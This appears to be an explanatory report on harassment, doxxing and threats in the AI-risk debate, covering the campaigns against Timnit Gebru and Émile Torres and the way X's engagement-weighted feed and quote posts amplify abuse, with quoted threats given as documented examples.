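# Harassment, doxxing and threats in online debates about AI risk

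## What counts as harassment, doxxing and a threat, and who is targeted over AI

The debate over AI risk is about how much harm artificial intelligence could do, how soon, and what companies and governments should do about it. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 drew many members of the public into what had been a fairly small argument among researchers, philosophers and the staff of a few laboratories. Most of that argument is ordinary disagreement, some of it rude. A smaller part is abuse of particular people, publication of their private details, and threats to hurt them. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The people who have faced hostility include critics of the AI companies, employees of those companies, and the politicians who have to decide between them.

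### The terms

Harassment is repeated or coordinated hostile contact aimed at a person, as distinct from criticism of that person's work. For example, if a researcher publishes an essay calling for government licences for the largest AI models, and a stranger responds with forty insulting emails in a fortnight, that is harassment. PEN America, a writers' organisation that publishes a manual on online abuse, prefers a wider definition, "pervasive or severe targeting", because a single death threat or published home address can do serious damage. The narrower definition excludes such single acts, but the terms "threat" and "doxxing" cover them.

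In a pile-on, many accounts attack one person at once, whether or not anyone coordinates them. An account with a large following quotes one sentence of Holt's essay, and by midnight two thousand strangers have called her a fraud, most of them only once. Because no single sender has done much, a pile-on is hard to address with rules about an individual's conduct. The Law Commission's *Reforms to protect victims of online abuse and safeguard freedom of expression*, a set of proposals for England and Wales, would apply only to someone who joins in deliberately, meaning to cause harm.

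Doxxing means publishing information that identifies or locates a person against their wishes, as when someone posts Holt's mobile number and the name of her daughter's school. The philosopher Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*, sorts the practice by what the target loses. "Deanonymizing" doxxing takes away anonymity, "targeting" doxxing takes away the obscurity that kept strangers from finding the person, and "delegitimizing" doxxing uses intimate facts to destroy credibility. Douglas also distinguishes doxxing from blackmail, defamation and gossip. A blackmailer makes a demand and publishes only if the victim refuses. Defamation has to damage a reputation, which publishing a phone number does not do. Gossip is hearsay, whereas doxxing reveals information that others can verify. The Australian online safety regulator eSafety likewise notes that doxxed information is usually accurate, so replying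 that it is all true does not answer the complaint.

Unmasking is the neutral word for revealing the legal name behind a pseudonym, usually in a newspaper. For example, a reporter finds that "Tern", a popular blogger who wants AI companies to publish their models freely, works at a bank, and prints the blogger's name. People dispute whether that counts as doxxing, and Douglas observes that the label already implies that the journalist did wrong. People also now use "doxxing" more loosely. "The Boys Who Cried 'Dox!'", a 2022 article in The Information, opens with a man who calls himself "completely, fully doxxed" and a reporter who at first pictures armed police at the door.

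A threat is a statement of intent to hurt someone. Someone sends Holt a message naming the hall where she will speak on Thursday and promising that she will not walk out of it. Among threats, US law denies free-speech protection only to "true threats", which convey a serious intent to commit unlawful violence. Much violent language falls well short of that. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), a study of posts about data centres by the Soufan Center, a security research group, found that posts which looked more rhetorical than credible tended to pair words like "arson" or "kill" with a vague target such as "everyone involved", and to name no particular person or place.

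A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear the consequences. For example, a colleague of Holt's who has drafted a similar essay sees the two thousand replies arrive and deletes the draft. This is the hardest of these harms to document because the withheld speech is never published.

Three messages to Holt illustrate the difference between criticism, harassment and a threat. One reader writes, "Your cost estimate is off by a factor of ten, and it was careless to publish it." This is harsh, but it concerns the work, and Holt can answer it by defending or correcting the figure. Another writes, "You are a paid parasite and everyone who has worked with you knows it." This is abuse that contains nothing she could answer, and it becomes harassment when the sender keeps going or recruits others. A third writes, "I know where you park. Thursday is your last day."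 This announces harm to a particular person on a particular day, and a single such message is enough to count as a threat. Real cases are often less clear. PEN America concedes that the boundary between harassment and combative but legitimate debate "can sometimes be murky", and that much offensive or intimidating speech breaks no law.

### The groups and their quarrels

AI ethics researchers study the harms AI systems do now, including biased decisions, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. They want these systems to be fair and accountable, and the people they affect to have a say. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI ethics and AI safety to the mid-2010s, and describes AI ethics as distinctive for putting the experience of affected communities at the centre. AI ethics researchers quarrel with the companies whose products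 they criticise.

AI safety advocates argue for slowing, regulating or securing advanced AI because of catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. Advocates now include engineers inside the laboratories and street campaigners, such as those who joined the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in July 2026. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, heard researchers in the field make much the same complaint, that the leading companies are racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind.

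The AI ethics and safety camps have been at odds for years, although both distrust an industry that polices itself. Roytburg and Miller identify two arguments behind the rift. The "distraction argument", from the ethics side, is that speculative catastrophes draw attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming, who often have little power and whose claims must wait until the hypothetical danger has passed. The "scoping argument", from the safety side, is that a demand for justice or inclusivity, however sound, may give an engineer nothing specific to build. Both arguments are partly about scarce resources, which helps explain the bitterness, because one camp's gain in funding or political attention can look like the other's loss.

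The two camps also seldom work together. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how they treat the other field. The model classed 95.4% as "disengagement", which includes papers that never mention the other field, and only 32 papers as "radical confrontation", meaning active efforts to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational. Since so few papers attack the other side, the insults that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe, such as accusing the founders of AI safety of malign intent or dismissing ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers", must circulate mostly outside the scholarly literature.

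Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and many call their position "effective accelerationism", or "e/acc". *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains the name as a counterpoint to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good per dollar or hour and has shaped much of AI safety. Accelerationists see safety advocates as obstacles to humanity's next great improvement. Some ethics researchers think the two groups are more alike than the groups themselves believe. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have grouped effective altruism with transhumanism, longtermism and several other future-minded ideologies in a single "TESCREAL bundle", named with an acronym of the ideologies.

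The staff of AI companies vary more in their views than critics on either side tend to assume. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still works there, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of this happening within a decade above 10%. An employee may therefore share most of a protester's fears and still be the person the protester shouts at. Those who stay commonly reason that somebody will build the technology and that it had better be somebody careful, which sounds like an excuse to campaigners for a pause.

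Legislators and local officials want some mix of safety rules, investment and re-election, and they can make enemies whether they restrict AI or support it. A bill to regulate AI models can anger accelerationists and some companies, and a vote for a data centre can anger people who live nearby. The Miami Herald reports that in April 2026, after the Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson voted for a data centre in his district, someone fired 13 rounds into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Such disputes are mainly about electricity, water and land and have little to do with losing control of AI, but they belong in this report because people are targeted for decisions they made about AI.

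### Why opponents come to look like enemies

In most political disputes, the losing side can try again. If a tax law does damage, a later parliament can repeal it, so people can see their opponents as merely mistaken, and being patient with them does little harm. But if safety advocates who warn of extinction are right, nobody will be left to repeal anything, and anyone who helps build the AI system is helping to kill everyone, however good their intentions.

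Estimates of expected deaths also give people who accept them a reason to treat the other side's persistence as worse than a mistake. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths, and one engineer's feelings or safety can start to look unimportant by comparison. Accelerationists can make a similar calculation. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million preventable deaths, and advocates of a pause would be responsible for them. Both calculations depend on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

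The stakes do not necessarily justify abuse, even for someone who cares about nothing else. Anyone who may be wrong about a matter of survival especially needs critics who feel free to speak, and frightening them off makes error more likely. Strong alarm is not a sign of derangement, either. Altman once wrote of AI as possibly "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asks whether, if that might be true, people should not be expected to "(non-violently) freak out" at some point. The question covers only non-violent reactions, which is an important limit.

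Fear that AI could end the world also only partly explains the hostility. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian report on threats to AI companies, attributes the growing hostility mostly to fears for jobs, the environment and social stability. People are also vicious about AI in disputes that don't involve existential risk. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 21 Reddit communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, many of which, judging by their names, focus on disputes over AI-generated pictures. They classed 30.0% of the posts there as toxic, against 4.4% in four general AI communities. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, and in the anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it.

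### Four grades of evidence

The target's own account is often the only evidence of a private message, and always the best evidence of fear. It cannot establish who sent the message or whether anyone organised the senders, and targets don't all use words like "threat" in the same way. Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned in May 2026, citing death threats over a data centre. According to the Miami Herald, one sender wished that board members would die of Lyme disease. That is vile, but by itself it expresses no intent to act, though other messages may have gone further.

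A reporter's check adds a second review of the evidence. The Wall Street Journal viewed records of an incident on April 15, 2026, in which a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee, showed a guard an envelope marked with an executive's name, and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The records make it very likely that this happened, but they don't show whether the man was delivering a warning or a threat. Reporters also choose which incidents to cover, and they are more likely to cover one involving a chief executive than one involving a graduate student.

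Police and court records give names and dates, and people who lie in them risk penalties, but a charge is still an allegation. According to Fortune (2026), a federal complaint alleges that the man arrested over the firebomb intended to kill Altman and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Il Post reports that he has pleaded not guilty. Two days after the firebomb, two other people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car, and Fortune reported that it was unclear whether they had meant to target him. These records also cover only possible crimes that have come to officials' attention, so they leave out nearly all pile-ons.

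Unlike the other three kinds of evidence, a survey can estimate how common an experience is within a defined group and whether it is becoming more common. It cannot confirm that any particular incident took place, and its estimate will be too high if people who have suffered abuse are more likely to respond. Ranking the four kinds from weak to strong would be a mistake, because a conviction is stronger evidence than any survey that a particular person made a threat but is nearly useless for estimating how many people receive threats.

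### Why there is no total

No published count covers harassment, doxxing and threats across the whole AI debate, but there are several partial counts, each measuring something different. The AI Incident Database (2026) has a category that includes doxxing, but it collects harms in which an AI system played a part, whereas this report concerns abuse between people. The Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language in the year to July 2026, mainly on X and Reddit, but it covered only posts about data centres, and most of the direct threats of violence were against buildings. Liferaft, a company that sells threat monitoring, reported a sevenfold rise in threats to AI executives and data centres between late February and May 2026. Il Post's account of that finding gives no starting number, and Liferaft has a commercial interest in the result.

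The Reddit figures come closest to measuring the debate itself, but they are not a count of harassment. Zhang and colleagues distinguished strong criticism from toxicity, which they defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make a reader leave a discussion, and they tested their automated detector against human judges. But a post calling all AI enthusiasts "disgusting ableists" is toxic without harassing anyone in particular, and the study left out replies and private messages, where much harassment occurs.

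The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University shows that hostility towards a group can be counted. It tracks hostility towards local officials in the United States by combining a dataset of incidents with repeated surveys and interviews. Hiller (2026) reports that the project has collected more than 2,000 incidents, over 6,500 survey responses in 13 waves and at least 275 interviews, and that the incident data and the surveys show similar trends. Local officials hold known offices, so researchers can list them and draw a sample. This would be hard to do for people who argue about AI, because nobody has a list of them and many write under pseudonyms. Companies also have little reason to publish their security logs.

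The gap limits what anyone can say about which groups face the worst abuse. Executives have security teams and access to reporters, so incidents involving them are likely to become public. A doctoral student who gets the same abusive message may tell only a couple of friends and close the account. A count of known cases by group would therefore depend on both how much abuse each group receives and how much of it becomes public, and nobody can yet separate the two.

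## How a harassment campaign forms: the attacks on Timnit Gebru and other critics of language models

Nobody can count the abuse across the whole debate, so the best evidence of how harassment develops comes from individual cases that reporters followed closely. The attacks on Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, are the best documented. They began almost two years before ChatGPT was released, after a dispute about a paper on the kind of language model that powers it.

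### Gebru's exit from Google

Gebru was well known for research showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with Black women than with white men. In autumn 2020 she wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Margaret Mitchell, who led the Google team with her; and several colleagues. Its title, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", likens large language models to a parrot that repeats phrases without understanding them. The paper reviewed earlier work on the energy used in training and the prejudice that models pick up from web text, and reported no new experiments.

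*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the paper had passed Google's internal review when Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, told Gebru in late November to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. On December 1 Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and made the process more open. Otherwise, she would leave after she'd had time to settle her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia replied the next evening that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", and cited the message to the list as conduct unfit for a manager.

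Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned. Google's version has some basis, because she had offered to leave under certain conditions. But she had set no date, and Google ended her employment at once. The wording mattered because her critics treated "fired" as a lie.

On December 4 Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, publicly repeated that Gebru had resigned and said the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication. Reviewers for a conference on fairness and technology later accepted the paper. Far more people supported Gebru than attacked her. By December 15 more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported.

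### Two critics supply a story

Pedro Domingos, a retired professor of computer science at the University of Washington, began tweeting about Gebru on December 11. *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* (Schiffer, 2021), a report for The Verge, quotes him as saying that if you criticise your company's work and "threaten to resign, you shouldn't be surprised if they let you". He also said that Gebru had created a toxic environment at Google, although he had no apparent inside knowledge of her departure.

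Michael Lissack had exposed fraud in the American municipal bond market in the 1990s, and later pleaded guilty to harassing executives at the bank where he had worked. He read a leaked copy of the paper, emailed his objections to Domingos, whom he did not know, and then published them in an essay. Domingos recommended the essay to his followers as a "devastating critique" by a "philosopher of science". Lissack had no expertise in AI, but the endorsement of a well-known AI professor gave his essay authority.

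Some of what Lissack wrote was ordinary criticism. He complained that the paper was an opinion piece that neglected trade-offs and competing hypotheses. It contained no experiments, so a reader could reasonably ask how much of it was argument and how much was evidence. But both men soon began criticizing Gebru personally. They said she was "obsessed with being a victim", and Lissack wrote that she "does not belong working anywhere as a corporate employee".

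Their complaints about Gebru's conduct had some basis. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and described a quarrel on an internal mailing list in the summer of 2020. Gebru had warned that a new text generator could produce racist and sexist language, and she objected when colleagues ignored her. She accepts that the argument became heated but says it proved productive. She also says a man wrote to her privately during the argument that he wasn't surprised people harassed her online, which suggests that she had received abuse before she left Google. Some colleagues evidently found her difficult to work with, but that hardly explains why a man who had never worked with her would tweet about her for weeks.

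### Anonymous accounts repeat it

Other Twitter accounts then took up the story, several of them new and anonymous. One, called "Jeff Jeffries", claimed to work at Google Brain, an AI laboratory, and showed a photograph of a Black man. Another, "Bili Franklin", claimed to be a Latinx product manager at Google. On December 31 "Franklin" posted screenshots from Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, in which someone had accused Gebru of "rancid egomaniacal outbursts". Domingos retweeted them as evidence of what people inside Google thought. Messages followed from more accounts, on Twitter and by email. Schiffer reports that some called Gebru a bitch, told her to "go back to Africa" or said that Google had hired her only because she is Black.

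Gebru suspected that many of these were sock puppets, fake profiles that one person runs to look like several people. A Google spokesperson told Schiffer that neither "Jeffries" nor "Franklin" worked there. This is good evidence that the accounts were deceptive, although if Google checked only the names, it could have missed an employee using an alias. The comments on Blind may have been genuine, because the forum requires a company email address. It is unknown who ran the Twitter accounts. Some people accused Domingos of creating one, which he denied to Goforth (2021) in the Daily Dot article *Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist after her Google ouster*.

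No one has shown that Domingos or Lissack wrote the racist messages. Gebru complains that such critics "hide behind civility and enable the trolls". The order of events is consistent with this, since the named critics gave their followers a reason to despise her and other people then added the slurs. But that doesn't prove the criticism caused the slurs. Gebru, a Black woman in a prominent dispute about racism at Google, might have received racist mail whatever Domingos wrote.

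When Bender reported one of Franklin's tweets as harassment, Domingos accused her of calling a Latinx and LGBTQ product manager a sock puppet merely for criticising Gebru. Franklin's biography, which may have been invented, made Bender's objection to abuse look like prejudice against a minority.

### Supporters become targets

In mid-December Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she was worried about the risks her supporters were taking, mainly that Google would retaliate against them. Within weeks several of them had attracted Lissack's attention. He tweeted about 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about the Gebru controversy. One person told Goforth that after she blocked him, he emailed her screenshots of her tweets to show that he was still watching.

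In February Lissack reported Bender to her university for "research misconduct". He emailed Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's former team, saying that she was "next", and told another member, Emily Denton, that their tweets had "crossed a line". Mitchell was already in trouble with Google for using an automated script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. On February 19 the company fired her, saying that she had removed confidential documents. Lissack wrote her an open letter, and after she tweeted that she had lost her health insurance, he emailed her former colleagues to suggest that she sign up for Obamacare.

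Lissack also targeted people with less standing. After a doctoral student at the University of Washington tweeted parts of an article by Domingos, Lissack posted a personal statement in which she discussed her health, and wrote that she should get help. He wrote "Karma is not a nice lady" and "You have been warned" to a woman who had been collecting screenshots of his tweets, and he also emailed her husband.

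Lissack told Schiffer that his post about the student was "an error", and that the woman with the screenshots had organised a campaign to get him banned, which "had to stop". He told Goforth that his only goal had been to show that the paper was poor science. That goal can explain his essay, but not the emails to a critic's husband, which had nothing to do with the paper's quality. He said of his time on Twitter, "I'm guilty. It happened. I'll learn from it."

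### Employers respond, or don't

Many of the posts tagged Dean, who said nothing in public about the campaign until March 1, 2021. He then tweeted that neither he nor Google had any connection with Lissack, and that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who did not want to hear from him. Gebru thinks the harassment would have been impossible without Dean. She is right that Domingos echoed Dean's December 4 statement when he claimed she had not been fired. A rebuke from Dean in December might also have deterred people who believed they were defending Google.

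But events at the University of Washington suggest that a rebuke has limited effect. In December the leaders of its computer science school publicly criticised Domingos for "belittling individuals" and for using the word "deranged". GeekWire printed the full statement, along with his reply that the school was "cowering before the Twitter mob". He kept tweeting about Gebru, and when Twitter lifted an eight-day suspension of Lissack's account on February 9, he welcomed Lissack back. Domingos had already retired, so the school had little power over him, and it had none over anonymous accounts. Dean's silence probably left Gebru more isolated, but it probably didn't keep the campaign going.

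### Domingos's side

Domingos regards himself as the person under attack. In his Quillette essay *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (January 2021), he traces the trouble to a different dispute, which began in early December 2020 when he criticised NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, for allowing ethics reviewers to reject papers. He saw this as an ideological test. He writes that a "small mob of social-justice radicals" then came after him, and that their leader called him a "shameful bigot", urged NeurIPS to ban him, and listed people who had liked or retweeted his criticism of her, many of them junior researchers.

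Much of Domingos's account is accurate. He was referring to Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed research at the chipmaker Nvidia. Schiffer confirms that she published a "block list" of people who had liked his posts, in order to "establish accountability on social media". She deleted the list and apologised after people on it protested. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that ethical scrutiny of AI research was "absolutely essential", but also that it was hard to argue with what Domingos had said about online attacks. Domingos's question about bias in ethics reviews was legitimate, and a public list of people who have liked a tweet can easily lead to their being harassed.

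Domingos told Goforth that Gebru had started it, but these events don't show that she was the aggressor. Anandkumar published the list, and Gebru says she had never heard of Domingos before he began tagging her. Goforth reports that Domingos posted a flurry of tweets on December 11 calling Gebru and her defenders "deranged activists", and that Gebru commented on them three times that day, first by linking to her team's account of how she had left. She later told him to go fuck himself, and he held this up as an example of how an AI ethicist speaks.

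Domingos's account of Anandkumar's departure from Twitter is also questionable. He writes that investors and customers put pressure on her company, and that he has "no doubt" that an ultimatum from it made her stop and apologise, but he offers no evidence of an ultimatum. Anandkumar said that she had closed her account "in the interest of my safety". Domingos had announced that he was contacting her employer, a tactic he condemns in the "cancel crowd". He defends this by saying that they punish people for their views, whereas he and his allies try to stop bullying. The distinction is fair, but his own department had accused him of belittling people, so his opponents could also claim to be stopping a bully.

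In his Quillette essay, Pedro Domingos tells readers to "mock them mercilessly" and "goad them into overreaching", and Gebru believes he was baiting her in this way. The essay is weak evidence of a plan against her, because he published it more than six weeks after his first tweets about her and its examples come from his quarrel with Anandkumar.

He writes that he suffered no professional consequences, "at least not in any formal way". Gebru had lost her job. "Who is fired? It's me," she told Schiffer. Google had dismissed her before her critics began attacking her, so they did not cause her dismissal.

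### Émile Torres and effective altruism

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former effective altruist who devised the "TESCREAL" label with Gebru, describes a similar sequence among people worried about the far future. *The "Mark Fuentes" Article Is Libelous* gives Torres's dated timeline, with screenshots. In August 2022 Torres began a series of magazine articles attacking effective altruism. From September, anonymous accounts appeared, posted about Torres and then went quiet. In October one sent the message, "Better be careful or an EA superhero will break your kneecaps". Torres also lists four threatening emails. One threatened to publish personal information. In another, from June 2023, the sender referred to a murder-suicide and hoped that something less extreme would make Torres change. Torres reported that email to the police in Germany, where Torres was living.

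In November 2022 a writer using the name "Mark Fuentes" published a long article accusing Torres of harassing opponents, misrepresenting philosophers in the movement and running fake accounts. By Torres's count, "Fuentes" posted 138 tweets in less than three weeks, 123 of them about Torres, and often tagged Torres's colleagues. Another account posted links to the article hundreds of times over the following months.

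Torres calls the article libellous, denies the accusations, and says it takes old screenshots out of context and quotes drafts that Torres had chosen not to publish. Torres acknowledges writing in one draft that a philosopher's argument was "overtly white-supremacist", but denies ever having called anyone in the movement a white supremacist. People who accept that argument might still understandably take the phrase personally.

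"Fuentes" claims to be a New York public defender with only loose ties to effective altruism, and denies contacting Torres except through a newsletter and a Twitter account. "Fuentes" refused to confirm this biography when a member of the movement asked in 2024. The refusal makes it harder to believe that a disinterested outsider wrote the article, though some of its accusations may still be true. Torres suspects a particular researcher of writing it, based on circumstantial evidence such as identical screenshots and accounts created minutes apart. The researcher saw a draft of Torres's case and called it false.

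Several of the anonymous accounts said they were hiding their names because Torres would harass them. The posts alone don't show whether some people were truly afraid of Torres or somebody had found a convenient excuse for anonymity.

The dates and screenshots make it plausible that Torres received these threats, but the evidence that effective altruists sent them is weaker. A message that mentions an "EA superhero" could have come from a member of the movement or from someone who wanted to embarrass it. Torres thinks one or two people were probably behind all of it, which would make "effective altruists" too broad a description of the culprits. In November 2022 Torres raised the matter with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Torres says its representative promised to try to help but warned that it could probably do little, which Torres took as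 unwillingness.

### Which stages need coordination

One person with an audience is enough to supply the story. Domingos and Lissack formed their opinions of Gebru separately and began to cooperate only after Lissack's email. They did much of this openly, tagging and promoting each other. The alliance gave Lissack readers and gave Domingos a critique to point to, but Domingos could have managed without it, since he had already been attacking Gebru in public on his own.

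Pursuing a target's supporters depends more on persistence than on how many people take part, and one energetic person can do it alone. Lissack accounts for most of the documented contact with Gebru's colleagues and defenders. An employer can also stay silent without anyone organising it, simply because nobody in charge decides to speak.

The repetition by anonymous accounts is harder to explain. Strangers who have read the same accusation can each add an insult without coordinating, especially when a social network keeps showing them the quarrel. One person with a dozen accounts can produce much the same effect, as can a group that plans its posts in a private chat. Torres's evidence of matching screenshots fits either one person using many names or several people sharing the same files. The platforms' login records could help distinguish these possibilities, but targets and reporters can't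 normally see them.

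## How X and other networks spread and sustain abuse

The campaign against Gebru ran mostly on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X the following year. Arguments about AI still gather there, most likely because most of the people involved already use the site. After Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which drew more than 100 million views, three Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed his warning, also on X, according to Lichtenberg. A researcher who posts there can reach laboratory staff, reporters and politicians at once, and none of them gains much by leaving while the others stay. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 X also stood out among networks as a place where people go for politics. The known cases may exaggerate X's share of the abuse, because reporters can read public posts far more easily than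 email or private chats.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

Suppose someone on X writes that Holt, the imaginary researcher from the earlier examples, is a fraud who wants to outlaw computers. X's "For You" feed picks posts for each viewer from accounts the viewer follows and also from strangers. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) explains that a model predicts how likely the viewer is to like each post, reply to it, quote it, report it, block its author and so on. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

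score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

X's public code gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights. X added the working weights to the code on August 13, 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent analysis of the code, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

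Some invented probabilities show how this can favour the attack on Holt. Say a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a calm post about her essay and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. That post scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. The viewer has a 6% chance of liking the hostile post, a 3% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. That post scores 0.03 + 0.15 − 0.023, or about 0.157, roughly double the calm post's score. If the chance of a report rose to 0.05%, the hostile post's score would drop to 0.063 and the calm post would rank higher. The real formula combines about sixty predictions, so either post could rank higher in practice.

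The penalty depends on how likely each viewer is to report the post. People who already dislike Holt are likely to reply and unlikely to report, so the post can rank high for them even if it ranks low for her friends. Her friends can't offset this by reporting the post together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* corrects a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights multiply predictions about each viewer, and the formula doesn't subtract a fixed amount for each report. Mass reports might still affect a post in other ways, such as prompting moderators to review it.

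X's code also cuts the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter, which slows the spread of an attack beyond the attacker's followers. But it lifts some little-seen posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place in the feed. This helps newcomers, and it could equally help a new account created to abuse Holt.

X changes these rules often. In early December 2026, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reported that posts X labels as pushing people to reply may no longer get any credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm the change was live. X had also built, but not switched on, a 70% cut for strangers' posts with unusually many reposts or link clicks, which it calls "negativity". The label for posts that push people to reply may do little for Holt, since an insult can attract many replies without asking for any.

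### Quote posts and large accounts

A quote post shows someone's post beneath the quoter's own comment. Holt's regular readers know her argument, but the quoter's followers see one sentence of it under a sneering comment, with a link to her account. *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016) found that quotes were far more visible than replies, because Twitter treated a quote as an ordinary post and did not by default show replies on other people's home timelines. Paid raters in that study judged 58% of quotes and 66% of replies to be insults. The sample seems to have consisted of posts containing hostile words, so neither figure estimates how common insults are. The comparison suggests that quotes were no ruder than replies, but were more dangerous because more people saw them.

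People who attract many quotes also seem to attract more abuse. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) examined people who used both Twitter and Gettr, a rival network popular with the American right. Their tweets were more toxic when they mentioned another account, and even more toxic when that account had a high "quote ratio", a measure of how heavily others quote it. This is a correlation, so quoting may bring hostility, or people may quote those they already dislike.

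A large audience can produce a lot of abuse even if almost everyone in it behaves well. Suppose an account with two million followers quotes Holt, and 400,000 people see the post. If one viewer in a thousand sends her a hostile message, she gets 400, and if one in fifty of those contains a threat, she gets eight threats. Reading all 400 messages at thirty seconds each would take her more than three hours. If the post had reached only 5,000 people who behaved the same way, she would have received five messages and probably no threats.

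The owner of the large account may never have asked anyone to contact her, and can truthfully say that nearly all of their followers left her alone. But someone who has seen this happen before can predict the 400 messages fairly well, so an owner who has seen it and keeps quoting private individuals is at least careless about the result.

Pedro Domingos directed attention in this way when he promoted Michael Lissack's essay and the "Franklin" screenshots, though nobody has shown how many of Gebru's abusers came from his audience. The hostility towards Coxon seems to have been less centralised. Lambert (2026) writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that "many factions" made a scapegoat of Coxon, using personal details and information about the account, but names no account that started it. A crowd may not need a leader if several groups with their own audiences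 notice the same person in the same week. Lichtenberg cites research on cascades, in which people copy what others have visibly done, and explains that an early post can set one off because of its timing or which accounts shared it first.

### Replies that reward escalation

The first reply to a toxic tweet may affect the rest of the conversation. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of more than 85,300 Twitter conversations. Among toxic conversations, those with more participants tended to be more toxic. When a conversation opened with a toxic tweet, the tone of the first reply was associated with the tone of the rest. People may imitate the first reply, but some subjects also make people angry from the start, and a study of existing conversations can't fully separate the two explanations.

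Targets sometimes escalate too. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (2022) followed authors from 79,800 conversations for nine weeks. Those who received toxic replies were more likely than other authors to keep talking and to be toxic themselves. Some also unfollowed the people who attacked them. Gebru escalated in this way with her obscene reply to Domingos.

Twitter's ranking once gave a large bonus to posts whose authors answered replies. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a New York University analysis of the code that Twitter released in 2023, relies on a file in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as much as 75. So if Holt objected to an insult and the insulter answered her, the exchange could push the insult into more feeds. She had to either leave the insult unanswered or risk spreading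 it.

X's current ranking weights still favour replies over likes, though X has made some changes that could help. In July 2026 it began giving more prominence to replies from people the reader already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). This may push strangers' insults further down the page, but strangers can still send them.

### What the feed experiments found

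Researchers can test whether X promotes hostile material. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in a mixed order.

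The ranked tweets expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations, a modest difference compared with how much the ratings ordinarily vary. The gap in expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political tweets. Participants wanted the ranked political tweets slightly less than the chronological ones, which undermines the defence that the ranking gives people what they want. The study compared the feeds at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

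In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American X users, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025). After three days with unchanged feeds, a browser extension moved hostile political posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their usual feeds. A post counted as hostile if a language model detected at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence.

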